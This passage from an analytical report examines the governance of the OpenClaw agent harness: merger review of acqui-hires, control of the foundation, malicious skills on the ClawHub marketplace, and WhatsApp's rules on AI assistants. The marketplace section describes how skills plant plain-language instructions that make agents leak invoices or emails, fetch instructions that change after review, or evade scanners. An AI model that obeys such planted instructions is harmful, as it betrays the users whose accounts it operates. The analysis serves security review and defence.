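The European Commission also considered the arrangement a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small to trigger an EU review. Seven member states asked the Commission to review it anyway. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that countries can't refer a deal they have no power to review themselves. An acqui-hire can therefore count as a merger in the EU without being reviewed.

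In the United States, companies must notify the government before large purchases of shares or assets, but hiring someone doesn't trigger that duty. Officials can still investigate a hire afterwards. In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said the agency would look at whether companies were using acqui-hires to avoid review.

OpenClaw would be a harder case for any of these authorities than Inflection was. OpenAI hired one person from a project with no significant sales, and every rival kept full access to the code. An authority that reviewed the hire would probably have cleared it. It might have asked whether OpenClaw would start to favour OpenAI's models, which is a competition question. But merger review isn't designed to decide who sets a harness's permission rules, so even much stricter review might not have protected users from a bad default.

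### Meta's purchase of Manus

Meta instead announced the purchase of Manus, a closed agent product whose maker runs the harness on its own servers, in December 2025. The price was reportedly more than $2 billion. Manus had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore, but China's commerce ministry began to examine the deal in January. In April 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to withdraw from it.

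Owning Manus would have given Meta far more control than OpenAI has over OpenClaw. The purchase included the servers, code and customer accounts, so Meta could have changed a permission rule for every user at once. But a purchase also gives governments a single transaction to block. China presumably intervened to keep technology and talent rather than to make agents safer, though a government worried about safety could use the same kind of power.

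OpenAI's case involved no comparable transaction. The main government decision Steinberger faced seems to have been about his visa. According to Heath (2026), in *OpenClaw's creator on joining OpenAI and what's next*, he was still waiting in late March for permission to move to the United States, although he had already started work.

### Who holds each part of OpenClaw?

"Control of OpenClaw" covers at least eight separate assets, and different people hold them.

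| Asset | Who holds it | What the holder can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright and licence | The copyright notice names the foundation | Very little to restrict existing copies, because the MIT licence already permits almost any use |
| Trademark | Not clear from the foundation's public statements | Set conditions for using the OpenClaw name |
| Code repository | The project's maintainers | Accept or reject changes to the official version |
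| Release rights | Maintainers with private credentials | Decide what users receive when they update |
| Marketplace | The project, with maintainers paid by Tencent | List, hide or remove skills on ClawHub |
| Paid staff | The foundation employs ten people, and Red Hat and Tencent pay others | Decide which work gets done first |
| Money | The University of Michigan, OpenAI and other donors | Keep the foundation going or withdraw support |
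| Founder's attention | OpenAI, as Steinberger's employer | Influence how he spends his working day |

The item in the first row is less valuable than it looks. OpenClaw's *Credits* gives the licence as "MIT, copyright OpenClaw Foundation", but contributors often keep the rights to the code they wrote. The licence already lets anyone use all of the code, and anyone, including the foundation, can build a closed product on it. The foundation has promised to keep future versions of OpenClaw under the MIT licence, but its board could presumably change its mind.

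Soon after the hire, Battelle (2026) doubted in *How Long Will Your Claw Be Open?* that the project would stay open. He had argued since 2024 that agents which book travel or manage a calendar won't work if they depend on Big Tech's business models. His worry makes more sense for the name, the updates and the marketplace than for the code people have already downloaded, which will stay free. The other assets will stay open only as long as the people who hold them want that.

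Release rights probably matter most for safety, because an official update can change the behaviour of very many agents. OpenClaw's release policy lists automated checks that each new version must pass, and a cancelled check blocks the release. Maintainers can make exceptions for a few specific test failures, but only through a reviewed policy change. These rules protect reasonably well against broken software, but they don't prevent the maintainers from deliberately releasing a version with weaker permission rules, as long as it passes the tests.

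It's also unclear who can publish a release. The project keeps its credentials and approval steps private, for good security reasons. A copy of OpenClaw's instructions for maintainers refers to "Peter-owned credential locators", meaning directions for finding Steinberger's credentials. This suggests that at least some of them were his when the instructions were written, though he may since have handed them to the foundation.

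### How independent is the foundation?

The foundation describes OpenClaw as "open and independent" and wants it to be neutral, so that every lab can connect its models on equal terms. Steinberger has pointed out that OpenAI hired him and didn't acquire OpenClaw. He describes the companies that support the foundation as sponsors, not owners.

All of this is compatible with the foundation's launch announcement, but that announcement also describes close ties to one lab. OpenClaw writes that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". OpenAI is a major donor and also supports the project with inference, the computing work of running models. Steinberger leads Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI that works on improvements the two organisations share.

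OpenAI's in-kind support may be worth more than its donation. In October, Steinberger claimed to have used $10 million worth of tokens in a single month, according to *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens* (Cawley, 2026), which noted that OpenAI could afford it. That is probably more than the foundation's ten employees cost in a year. He may have used some of those tokens for other OpenAI work. Still, a founder used to that much computing power would find it hard to leave his employer over a disagreement about default settings.

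Suppose the foundation's engineers wanted to turn the sandbox on for every new user. OpenAI, which lets people use their ChatGPT subscriptions in OpenClaw, might worry that the harder set-up would drive away customers. Steinberger would then have to settle a dispute in which his employer had money at stake. He might well side with the engineers, but if he didn't, outsiders couldn't tell whether he had made an honest technical judgement or protected OpenAI's sales.

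Some good evidence suggests that OpenAI hasn't captured the project. OpenClaw still works with rivals' models, and the University of Michigan is the foundation's largest donor. Red Hat employs a core maintainer and Tencent has added full-time ones, so people OpenAI doesn't pay would resist a decision that blatantly favoured it. Steinberger already had the final say before he joined OpenAI, so OpenAI didn't create the concentration of power in one person.

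The code seems independent of OpenAI, but the project's direction seems much less so. OpenAI probably couldn't close OpenClaw, or quietly remove support for Claude, without a revolt. It could influence smaller decisions that few people notice, such as which model the set-up wizard suggests first or which security problem gets attention in a given month.

Published rules could settle some of these doubts, but the launch announcement includes no bylaws or list of directors. The foundation hasn't said publicly who appoints or removes directors, whether the board can overrule Steinberger, whether he must step aside when OpenAI's interests are involved, or who, if anyone, has written authority to order an emergency release. Morin, the first outside member of the board, founded the investment firm Offline Ventures, and the foundation's donors include Offline Holdings, which is presumably connected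 to that firm.

Other projects are more open about this. The Rust Foundation, for example, publishes its *Bylaws*, which make support for the Rust programming language its primary purpose. More information about OpenClaw should become public eventually, because American charities must show their application for tax-exempt status to anyone who asks, and their annual returns list directors and finances. But the public copies of those returns can omit donors' names, and they wouldn't show who decides on a default.

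### How sponsors get board seats in other foundations

Some open-source foundations give paying sponsors board seats under written rules. *How many open source board seats can sponsorship buy?* (Robertson, 2026) compared the boards of nine organisations as they stood on 15 November 2026 and found two that do this, the PHP Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation.

| Organisation | Seats tied to payment | What the rules allow |
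|---|---|---|
| PHP Foundation | 6 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |
| OpenJS Foundation | 4 of 8, or 5 if the chair's earlier seat counts | One for each top-tier member, with no upper limit |
| MariaDB Foundation | Unknown, though 5 of 9 directors represent companies | No reserved seats |
| W3C | None by payment level | Members elect 7 of 11 directors, with one vote each |
| Drupal, Joomla, TYPO3 and WordPress | None | None |

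(The ninth is MySQL, which Oracle owns, so it has nothing to sell to sponsors.)

If all ten PHP directors vote, a measure that requires a two-thirds majority needs seven votes. The six sponsors can't pass one alone, so the other four directors can block it together. If the sponsors held one more of the ten seats, they could pass any such measure without outside votes.

An organisation's legal form also affects whom it is supposed to serve. The OpenInfra Foundation, which looks after software for running data centres, is a trade association under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code and can openly promote the common interests of its industry. OpenClaw's foundation is a charity under section 501(c)(3), so it has to serve the public and can't be run for the private benefit of a donor. That rules out obvious favours, but a regulator would find it hard to object to a technical choice that happened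 to suit OpenAI.

OpenAI may have more influence over OpenClaw than a PHP sponsor with a board seat has over PHP, even if OpenAI has no vote on the OpenClaw board. A director attends a few meetings a year and can be outvoted, while Steinberger, whom OpenAI hired, makes technical decisions every week. A rule that only limited sponsors' seats would therefore miss most of OpenAI's influence over OpenClaw. A better rule would also cover the employers of people who can approve releases.

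The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, spreads influence among several large companies. According to *AAIF Hits 10 Projects. Its CTO on What to Adopt Now* (Smith, 2026), it began in December 2025 with three projects and had ten by late October. Of the first three, Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, Block contributed the goose harness, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard way to leave instructions for coding agents. The top-paying members at launch also included Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

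Competitors on the same board have good reason to watch each other, so it would be harder for one lab to shape a shared standard to its own advantage. This structure therefore protects neutrality better than OpenClaw's does, but it isn't obviously better for safety. The board controls the budget and decides which projects may join, but each project sets its own technical direction, so the board can't easily require goose to run in a sandbox. The large members also all sell models or computing power, and they might all oppose a safety rule that made agents use less of both. OpenClaw can at least act quickly when its founder is convinced.

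### What can the foundation enforce?

The foundation's strongest power is over default settings. The maintainers could turn on the sandbox and approval prompts for new installations in a single release. This would protect new users who never open the settings, though others would turn the protections off after their first failed task. The foundation would also have to decide whether to change existing users' settings, which might suddenly stop their agents from working.

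Before version 2.0, the project had published 106 releases in 230 days, roughly one every two days, so it could deliver a security fix very quickly. Then it published nothing for nearly seven weeks while it rebuilt the software. Anyone who relied on ordinary releases could have waited that long for a fix. Rudolph explains that the amount of work had outgrown the project's release process, which the developers rebuilt at the same time.

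The foundation can publish a fix but can't install it on people's machines. It can, however, reach some of the larger operators directly. Tencent, for example, has a private channel for sharing vulnerability reports with the project, so the company may be able to protect its users before attackers learn about a flaw.

If the foundation owns the OpenClaw trademark, it could also use the name to influence hosting companies, by letting them advertise "OpenClaw hosting" only if they turn on the sandbox and install security fixes within, say, a week. Many of their customers search for OpenClaw by name, so an honest hosting company would have a good reason to comply.

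The Firefox web browser shows how trademark control works and where its limits are. In 2006, its maker, Mozilla, objected when Debian, a free operating system, distributed a modified version under the Firefox name. Debian kept its modified code and renamed the browser Iceweasel, a name it used for about ten years. Mozilla could control the use of its name, but it could not stop Debian from distributing the modified browser. Someone could likewise remove the permission checks from OpenClaw and release it under another name in an afternoon.

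OpenClaw had about 81,000 forks by late August, nearly five times as many as in January, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Most are probably not rival products, because developers often make a fork just to suggest a change, but any of them could become one. The MIT licence has no rules about acceptable use, so the foundation can't sue someone under it for using the software to run scams. The foundation could add such rules to future versions, but that would break its promise to stay under the MIT licence, and anyone who disliked the rules could continue from the last version without them.

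Companies that build on OpenClaw make their own safety decisions, and some are stricter than the foundation. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw with the OpenShell sandbox, so its users are safer than those who accept the foundation's defaults. Microsoft built its business agent, Scout, on OpenClaw's technology and gives each agent its own identity. A government that wanted safer workplace agents might get quicker results from these two companies than from the foundation, because both have full-time legal departments and large customers they could lose.

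Since the foundation can't see what individual agents do, it has to prevent harm through the code and settings it publishes. EU law may give it some duties as a steward of open-source software, but a duty to handle vulnerabilities well wouldn't let it see what the agents do.

ClawHub is different because the project still runs it as a service. Its operators can see what people upload and remove a dangerous skill from the listing for everyone at once, though they have missed malicious skills before. A fork of OpenClaw can still install skills from ClawHub, so a rule there may apply even to people who have left the official version, unless they get their skills elsewhere.

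## Can skill marketplaces keep dangerous skills out?

ClawHub, OpenClaw's official skill marketplace, has scanned skills for malware since February 2026. Malicious skills have still got through, partly because many contain no malicious code for a scanner to find. It is hard to say how common they are because the published audits counted different things.

### From the author to the agent

A skill author writes a plain-language file called SKILL.md, which explains what the skill is for and what steps to follow. Most authors stop there. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, published data on 67,453 skills that ClawHub held on 31 May. Only about a fifth came with any other files, and a tenth with code. (Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation, and several co-authors work for NVIDIA, which supplies one of ClawHub's scanners.)

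A skill's author uploads the files or links to a copy elsewhere. ClawHub runs three scanners on the skill. A language model, almost always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then weighs their results and information about where the skill came from, and labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Koc and colleagues propose that ClawHub also sign each approved skill, so that a harness could check that it had received the reviewed copy. ClawHub hadn't built this by the end of May.

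A user can install a skill with a single sentence. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) explains that when a user asks OpenClaw for a skill by name, the agent turns the request into a call to ClawHub. If the agent can't tell which skill the user means, it searches and picks the top result. OpenClaw comes with ClawHub connected, while users of two smaller harnesses, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, have to add it themselves.

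At first the model receives only a short description of each installed skill. When a description seems to fit the task, the harness loads the full instructions, and the agent follows them with whatever access it already has.

This is why a skill can do harm without any malicious code. Suppose the business owner's bill-paying skill told her agent to email a copy of every invoice to an address "for bookkeeping". The agent would use her own email account in the ordinary way, and an antivirus program would find nothing wrong. The same instruction would be useful if the address belonged to her accountant.

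In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reported on 35,878 skills that people had submitted to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. It classed 6,637 as malicious, and 62% of those had no malicious code, only instructions in plain language. One skill for writing sales emails copied every message to an outsider. Another made the agent always report zero malaria in Nigeria.

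Automatic checks have trouble with such cases because legitimate skills also send data elsewhere. NVIDIA's scanner flagged possible data theft in 2.9% of the skills that ClawHub judged clean and 3.9% of those it judged suspicious, so the warning barely separates the two groups.

### Why the audits disagree

The company Koi Security ran the first large audit, examining all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Underhill (2026) reported the results on 3 February in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub*. Two days later, Snyk (2026), which sells tools for finding software flaws, published a scan of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another registry, skills.sh.

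*ClawdPwned*, a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, judged 2,556 skills against a standard list of security risks for language-model software. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills still getting past ClawHub's checks and reported on them around June.

| Audit | Period | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
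|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | To early February 2026 | 2,857 | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk | 5 February 2026 | 3,984 | Skills with a critical flaw | 534 (13.4%) |
| Snyk | 5 February 2026 | 3,984 | Skills with any flaw | 1,467 (36.8%) |
| Snyk | 5 February 2026 | 3,984 | Malicious skills, confirmed by a person | 76 (1.9%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | Early 2026 | 2,556 | Skills that were likely malicious | 49 (1.9%) |
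| Unit 42 | February to May 2026 | Not given | Malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked | 5 cases |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May 2026 | 67,453 | Automated verdicts of "malicious" | 206 (0.3%) |

Most of the disagreement comes from the difference between flawed and malicious skills. A malicious skill is meant to do harm, while a flawed one may come from an honest author who left a password in the text. Snyk also counts a skill as flawed if it reads web pages that strangers can edit, because a stranger could plant instructions there. About 18% of the ClawHub skills read such pages, often because reading web pages was their whole purpose.

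Snyk's headline calls all 1,467 flawed skills "malicious payloads", but its staff confirmed malice in only 76, or about one in nineteen. The larger number is a poor measure of how many authors are malicious, but it is still useful for deciding what to install, because an attacker can exploit an honest author's mistake.

Snyk and *ClawdPwned* both put the share of malicious skills at 1.9%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies probably found some of the same skills. At least two publisher accounts appear in both sets of results.

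Koi's rate was six times higher because 335 of its 341 malicious skills seemed to come from a single campaign. Without that campaign, Koi would have found 6 malicious skills in about 2,500, or 0.2%, so one attacker with an automated script can change the result of an audit. Snyk finished its scan after Koi had exposed the campaign, and ClawHub may already have removed many of the campaign's skills by then.

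Later counts of the same campaign were higher. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February another security team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. This is hard to reconcile with Snyk's count of 76 on the same date, unless the larger count includes skills that ClawHub had removed or that Snyk's scan did not cover.

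Auditors also disagree about whom a skill must harm to count as malicious. *ClawdPwned* lists a skill for manipulating Reddit votes with many accounts, which someone might install for exactly that purpose. ClawHub gave a "malicious" verdict to a browser skill that advertised ways around websites' bot checks. Unit 42's five cases include a financial-advice skill that sent users to links chosen to earn its publisher a commission, which some people would call undisclosed advertising.

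ClawHub's own figure of 0.3% is the lowest, but it doesn't prove that the marketplace became forty times safer, because ClawHub had grown about 24-fold since Koi's audit and the verdicts came from a language model rather than human reviewers. The model also labeled 37.8% of the skills "suspicious", meaning someone should check them before trusting them. One of these was a television remote control skill written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, which was flagged because it could also take commands through Telegram without clearly disclosing this.

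Nearly everyone who publishes these numbers has something to gain from them. Snyk and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against malicious skills, and Palo Alto Networks now lists Koi's product among its own. The OpenClaw Foundation has an interest in low numbers. I trust the counts of confirmed cases more than any of the percentages.

### How ClawHub responded

OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal in February, soon after the first audits. Google owns VirusTotal, as The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) notes. According to OpenClaw, the system checks each new skill against files in VirusTotal's database. If there is no match, a tool that uses Google's Gemini model reads the whole package and summarises what it does. ClawHub then approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans every active skill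 daily.

At first this scan ran after publication, so a skill could be available before anyone had a result. By the end of May, the checks ran before a skill entered the catalogue. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would also help screen skills.

OpenClaw warned users that a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe, and that a plain-language instruction to do harm won't match any virus signature.

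ClawHub also takes reports by email, and skill authors can use the same address if they think a scanner has wrongly flagged their work. Reports can work well. When Unit 42 reported the five skills it had found, OpenClaw deleted them all and banned the accounts. But reports depend on somebody noticing a malicious skill, and eight of the 76 that Snyk found were still available when it published its audit.

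Checks on publishers have been weaker. In February, anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old could publish a skill. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* found that no marketplace linked skills to verified identities, so ClawHub couldn't have told the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance.

ClawHub has since done more to stop outsiders from using its name. According to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, an automatically generated Chinese news brief, a security company in June found 23 listings that outsiders had published under official-looking OpenClaw or ClawHub names. ClawHub tightened its naming rules the same day and removed all 23 within two days. There was no evidence of malicious code in them.

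The scanning missed the five skills in Unit 42's cases. Two installed programs that stole data from Macs, a third was built to escape the scanners, and the other two tried to profit from users' financial decisions. One of the data-stealing skills passed ClawHub's audit even though it used the same kind of fake set-up step as more than 300 skills in the campaign Koi had exposed, which should have made it easier to catch.

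### Did the screening work?

Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after measurement as of late 2026. *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in November on research by Acronis, a security company. The number of skills examined and the period covered aren't given, so some of the 575 may date from the winter. VirusTotal's October figures work out to 18.5% of skills being malicious, but people are more likely to submit a skill they already distrust, and the skills didn't all come from ClawHub.

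A proper test would take a random sample of listed skills, have people judge them by a fixed definition of malicious, and repeat this some months later. It would also count installations, because a malicious skill with 10,000 users matters more than 500 that nobody has downloaded. The attackers behind the winter campaign had inflated their download counts and ratings to rank higher. The test would also measure how long each malicious skill stayed listed.

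ClawHub is well placed to run such a test because its staff already have some human-checked verdicts. Koc and colleagues left these out of their first release but suggest that a later version could include more.

Even a perfect check at publication would miss later changes. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June experiment in which the security company AIR got a harmless test skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that the skill contained an instruction to fetch further instructions from a web address, and that AIR changed the content at that address after the review.

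ClawHub's daily rescans can catch a change to a skill itself, but not necessarily a change to content that the skill fetches from another website and runs. Snyk found that 2.9% of ClawHub skills fetched and ran outside content, compared with 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. A marketplace could ban this practice with fairly little inconvenience to honest authors. Some risk of prompt injection would remain, because a marketplace couldn't ban skills from reading any outside data. A weather skill, for example, has to look up the weather.

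Attackers also change the skill itself. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had cloned existing skills and added code to steal passwords later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, though that doesn't show how many people were harmed.

### What a 90% scanner would do

Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 300 are malicious. Its scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

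| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Harmless | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 755 | 9,245 | 10,000 |

The scanner reduces the share of malicious skills from one in 33 before the scan to about one in 308 among those that pass. However, 64% of the skills it flags are harmless, so blocking every flagged skill would remove almost two harmless skills for each malicious one.

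The flags become less reliable as malicious skills become rarer. If only 30 of the 10,000 skills were malicious, which is about the share in ClawHub's own data, the same scanner would catch 27 and flag roughly 499 harmless ones, so about 95% of its flags would be wrong.

ClawHub's real numbers look similar. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills with a "malicious" verdict and 4.4% of those with a "clean" one. But it flagged 5,225 skills in total, and only 150 of them, or 3%, received a "malicious" verdict. The 73% may also overstate how well VirusTotal detects malicious skills, because the language model that produces the verdict uses VirusTotal's result as one of its inputs.

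NVIDIA's scanner flagged nearly half of all skills but only 14 of the 206 with a "malicious" verdict. This is at least partly because it looks for skills that request broad permissions or lack an explanation of what they do, whereas VirusTotal mostly looks for known malware.

Combining the scanners by a simple rule wouldn't help much. Together, the three scanners flagged 53% of the marketplace's skills, so blocking every flagged skill would remove about half the marketplace. All three flagged the same skill in only 468 cases, so blocking only those skills would let most threats through. Of the 206 "malicious" skills, 50 had no flags from any scanner. The language model identified those from other evidence, such as the skill's origin and moderation history. This is a good reason to have a model or a person weigh the scan results, as ClawHub does.

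False alarms also take up the time of whoever reads them. *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how a small firm ran NVIDIA's scanner on 107 skills, plug-ins and sets of configuration files and got 276 serious warnings. The firm checked each warning and found that 269 were false alarms and none pointed to anything malicious. Some of the false alarms came from skills that quoted an attack to warn the agent about it. The scanner then blocked nine of ten malicious skills that the firm had planted. These rates may not apply to ClawHub, because ten is a very small sample and the firm had switched off the scanner's language model.

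A real scanner's 90% detection rate also wouldn't stay fixed. NVIDIA's scanner is open source, so a patient attacker can test a skill against it and keep editing until the skill passes. The malicious skills that get through are therefore likely to come from the more capable attackers.

### Who pays for review?

ClawHub doesn't charge authors to list a skill, so it loses money on every submission. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 25,504 skills that ClawHub marked as suspicious in May would take one full-time reviewer about 6,400 hours, or three and a half years.

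New skills would keep arriving in the meantime. Snyk counted more than 500 submissions a day in early February. If 37.8% of those were suspicious, each day's submissions would need about 47 hours of review, a full day's work for six people. The foundation has only ten employees, so it has to rely on software for nearly all of this review.

Much of that software comes from companies with a stake in OpenClaw or in AI generally. Google owns VirusTotal, NVIDIA supplies another scanner, and OpenAI's model produces the verdicts. OpenClaw doesn't seem to have said what, if anything, it pays for these tools. If one of these companies lost interest and withdrew its tool, that could leave a gap in the screening.

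Security companies do some of the human review. Staff at Snyk and Unit 42 examined skills and published their findings, presumably because the reports help sell their products. Users benefit, but this sales motive gives the companies a reason to look for alarming cases rather than check thousands of dull ones.

ClawHub could charge authors instead. Apple's standard fee for app developers is $99 a year. At that price, the twelve accounts behind the winter campaign would have cost $1,188, or about a dollar for each malicious skill. The attackers were already using malware that sells for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Underhill. A fee that size would hardly have deterred them, but it might well put off a hobbyist who wants to share a useful skill for free.

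Identity checks would probably do more than banning accounts. An attacker can replace a banned account in a week. Replacing a verified identity is harder, although criminals do buy stolen ones. The marketplace could limit the cost by checking only authors who request access to money, passwords or email for their skills. It could also keep basic listing free and charge companies for a smaller catalogue of skills that a person has read. Large companies already pay for software audits, so some would probably pay for this catalogue.

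### App stores and package registries

Other software marketplaces have faced these problems for years. Package registries such as npm and PyPI, which distribute JavaScript and Python code, are the most like ClawHub, while app stores are much stricter.

| | Apple's App Store | npm and PyPI | ClawHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Paid account and an identity check | Free account with an email address | Free, through a GitHub account |
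| Review before listing | Automated checks and human reviewers | No routine human review | Scanners and a language model |
| Removal | Apple delists the app and can stop installed copies from running | The registry deletes the package, but installed copies remain | ClawHub deletes the skill and may ban the account, but installed copies can remain |
| Installation from elsewhere | Difficult on an iPhone in most countries | Easy | Easy |

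ClawHub now checks submissions more thoroughly than a typical package registry, but it has much less information about its authors than Apple has about its developers. Snyk compares the skill ecosystem to the early years of npm and PyPI and argues that skills are more dangerous because they inherit all of the agent's permissions.

Removal works badly wherever people can copy freely. Koc and colleagues cite a study of PyPI in which malicious packages that researchers had already discovered remained available from mirror sites, which keep copies of a registry. The same thing has happened with skills. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a campaign that has published fake versions of popular coding skills since July. The attacker's original account is gone, but on 26 November AIR still counted 487 public code repositories containing the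 malware, 413 of them forks. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reported that one of the malicious skills was also still listed on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

Amazon's marketplace for Alexa, its voice assistant, may be the most useful comparison. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 Alexa skills, which found weak vetting and incomplete information about permissions. Developers could also change how a skill behaved after Amazon approved it. Amazon had far more money to spend on review than the OpenClaw Foundation does, so money alone probably won't keep dangerous skills out of ClawHub.

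Apple's reviewers also make mistakes, but the iPhone confines each app, so a malicious app that passes review normally can't read another app's files. OpenClaw has no sandbox by default, so a malicious skill may reach everything the agent can. ClawHub's reviewers therefore need to make fewer mistakes than Apple's to give users the same protection, and they have fewer resources.

### Would strict rules drive authors away?

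Automated scanning doesn't seem to have driven many authors away from ClawHub. ClawHub grew from 2,857 skills to more than 67,000 in the four months after scanning began. But scanning requires very little of honest authors, so this growth doesn't show how they would react to a fee, an identity check or a two-week wait for a reviewer.

Skill authors who disliked such rules could publish elsewhere. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) compares how several marketplaces evaluate skills for software engineering. ClawHub concentrates on security and runs five language-model checks in addition to its scanners. SkillHub includes security in a broader quality rating, along with criteria such as practicality and innovation. SkillsMP publishes no evaluation data. The comparison does not show that any author has switched marketplaces to avoid ClawHub's checks.

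ClawHub's best defence against losing authors is its position as OpenClaw's default marketplace. Authors want users, and most users will probably install whatever their agent finds first. ClawHub could use this position to reward good behaviour without banning anyone, for example by ranking verified authors higher in search. Since an uncertain agent picks the top result, even a small change in ranking could prevent many installations of dangerous skills.

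A harness maker could go further and accept only skills that its own marketplace had signed. A company with a closed harness could enforce this fairly well, much as Apple does with apps. It could also use the rule to keep out rivals' skills, and it would have to make an exception for skills users write themselves. OpenClaw is open source, so anyone could remove the check from its code.

The availability of skills elsewhere matters less when a skill harms its own user than when it helps the user harm others. The business owner doesn't want a skill that steals her passwords, so she has no reason to avoid ClawHub's checks, and better screening would protect her even if many unscreened registries existed. If someone wants a skill for manipulating votes or running a scam, ClawHub can refuse to list it, but most skills are only text, so that person can copy one from a website and paste it into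 the agent's chat.

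## Can messaging services and operating systems decide which agents reach people?

A messaging service can shut out agents that use its official business interface, as Meta did on WhatsApp in January 2026. The European Commission has since ordered Meta to let rival assistants back in, because the ban seemed to protect Meta's own assistant. This makes it harder to rely on such bans for safety, since companies can use the same power to exclude both dangerous agents and competitors. Messaging services also have much less control over agents that work through a person's own account, as OpenClaw does.

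### Two ways into WhatsApp

Companies can officially connect their software to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. A company that uses it accepts Meta's business terms, so Meta knows whom to hold responsible and can end the access. Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of competition policy at the Commission, explained in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that until January, people could use the API to chat with ChatGPT or a smaller assistant as they might message an online travel agent. Some of these assistants were agents. Poke, for example, connects to a user's email, calendar and files, and can reschedule meetings or book trips.

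The other route is to link the agent to the user's own account. WhatsApp lets people link a computer to their phone to read and send messages in a browser. OpenClaw's documentation page *WhatsApp* describes this kind of connection, which uses a software library called Baileys. OpenClaw has no separate WhatsApp channel through Twilio, which sells access to business messaging. A freeCodeCamp tutorial, *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*, also instructs users to connect through the linked-devices feature. So when the business owner links her agent, it appears on her account as another device.

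St. Martin Agency's set-up guide *Connecting OpenClaw to WhatsApp via Baileys* (2026) explains that Baileys is unofficial and that its developers reverse-engineered how WhatsApp Web communicates. The guide warns that WhatsApp may ban the phone number and advises using a separate one, but doesn't cover how often bans happen.

Meta would find this route hard to police. WhatsApp encrypts personal messages end to end, so Meta can't read the owner's instructions or the agent's replies. It can see how many messages an account sends and whether recipients report it. That might expose an agent that texts thousands of strangers, but an agent that sends its owner ten replies a day looks much like a person. Meta could search for technical traces of Baileys, though the library's developers could then remove them. Each mistaken ban would also cut an ordinary person off from friends and customers.

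How easily someone can avoid WhatsApp depends on whom the agent needs to reach. The owner can easily text her own agent through Telegram instead. But if her suppliers only use WhatsApp, the agent can't message them anywhere else.

### How Meta banned rival assistants

Meta began building its own assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp in Italy and other EU countries in March 2025. On 15 October it changed its business terms to bar AI providers from the business interface if AI was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" they offered (Italian Competition Authority, 2025). Meta would decide what counted as primary "in its sole discretion". A restaurant could still use AI to take orders, but OpenAI couldn't offer ChatGPT through the interface. The ban applied to new assistants immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026.

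Kirkwood (2026) reports in *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU's Competition Law* that 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp. Luzia, a Spanish assistant, had been available on WhatsApp since April 2023. Luzia's maker asked Meta to exempt some types of message, and OpenAI offered to help pay for running the infrastructure. According to the Italian authority, neither the request nor the offer produced a result.

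Italy was the first to order Meta to immediately suspend the new terms (Italian Competition Authority, *A576*, press release, 24 December 2025). The European Commission had opened its own case for the rest of the European Economic Area on 4 December. Meta put the terms into effect in January, except in Italy and Brazil.

Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* gives the dates of the events that followed. On 9 February the Commission warned Meta that it might impose temporary measures. On 4 March Meta readmitted the assistants for a fee. On 15 April the Commission told Meta that, in its preliminary view, the fee had the same effect as the ban. Ribera later said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain but gave no figure.

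On 9 June, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore access to WhatsApp within five working days, free of charge and on the terms that applied before 15 October, according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its yearly turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Based on Meta's 2024 worldwide turnover of about €152 billion, those limits would be roughly €15 billion and €21 million a day, though the actual limits would depend on a later year's turnover.

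Meta objected that the order let OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free. It complained of "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. The court had apparently not ruled on the appeal by early December.

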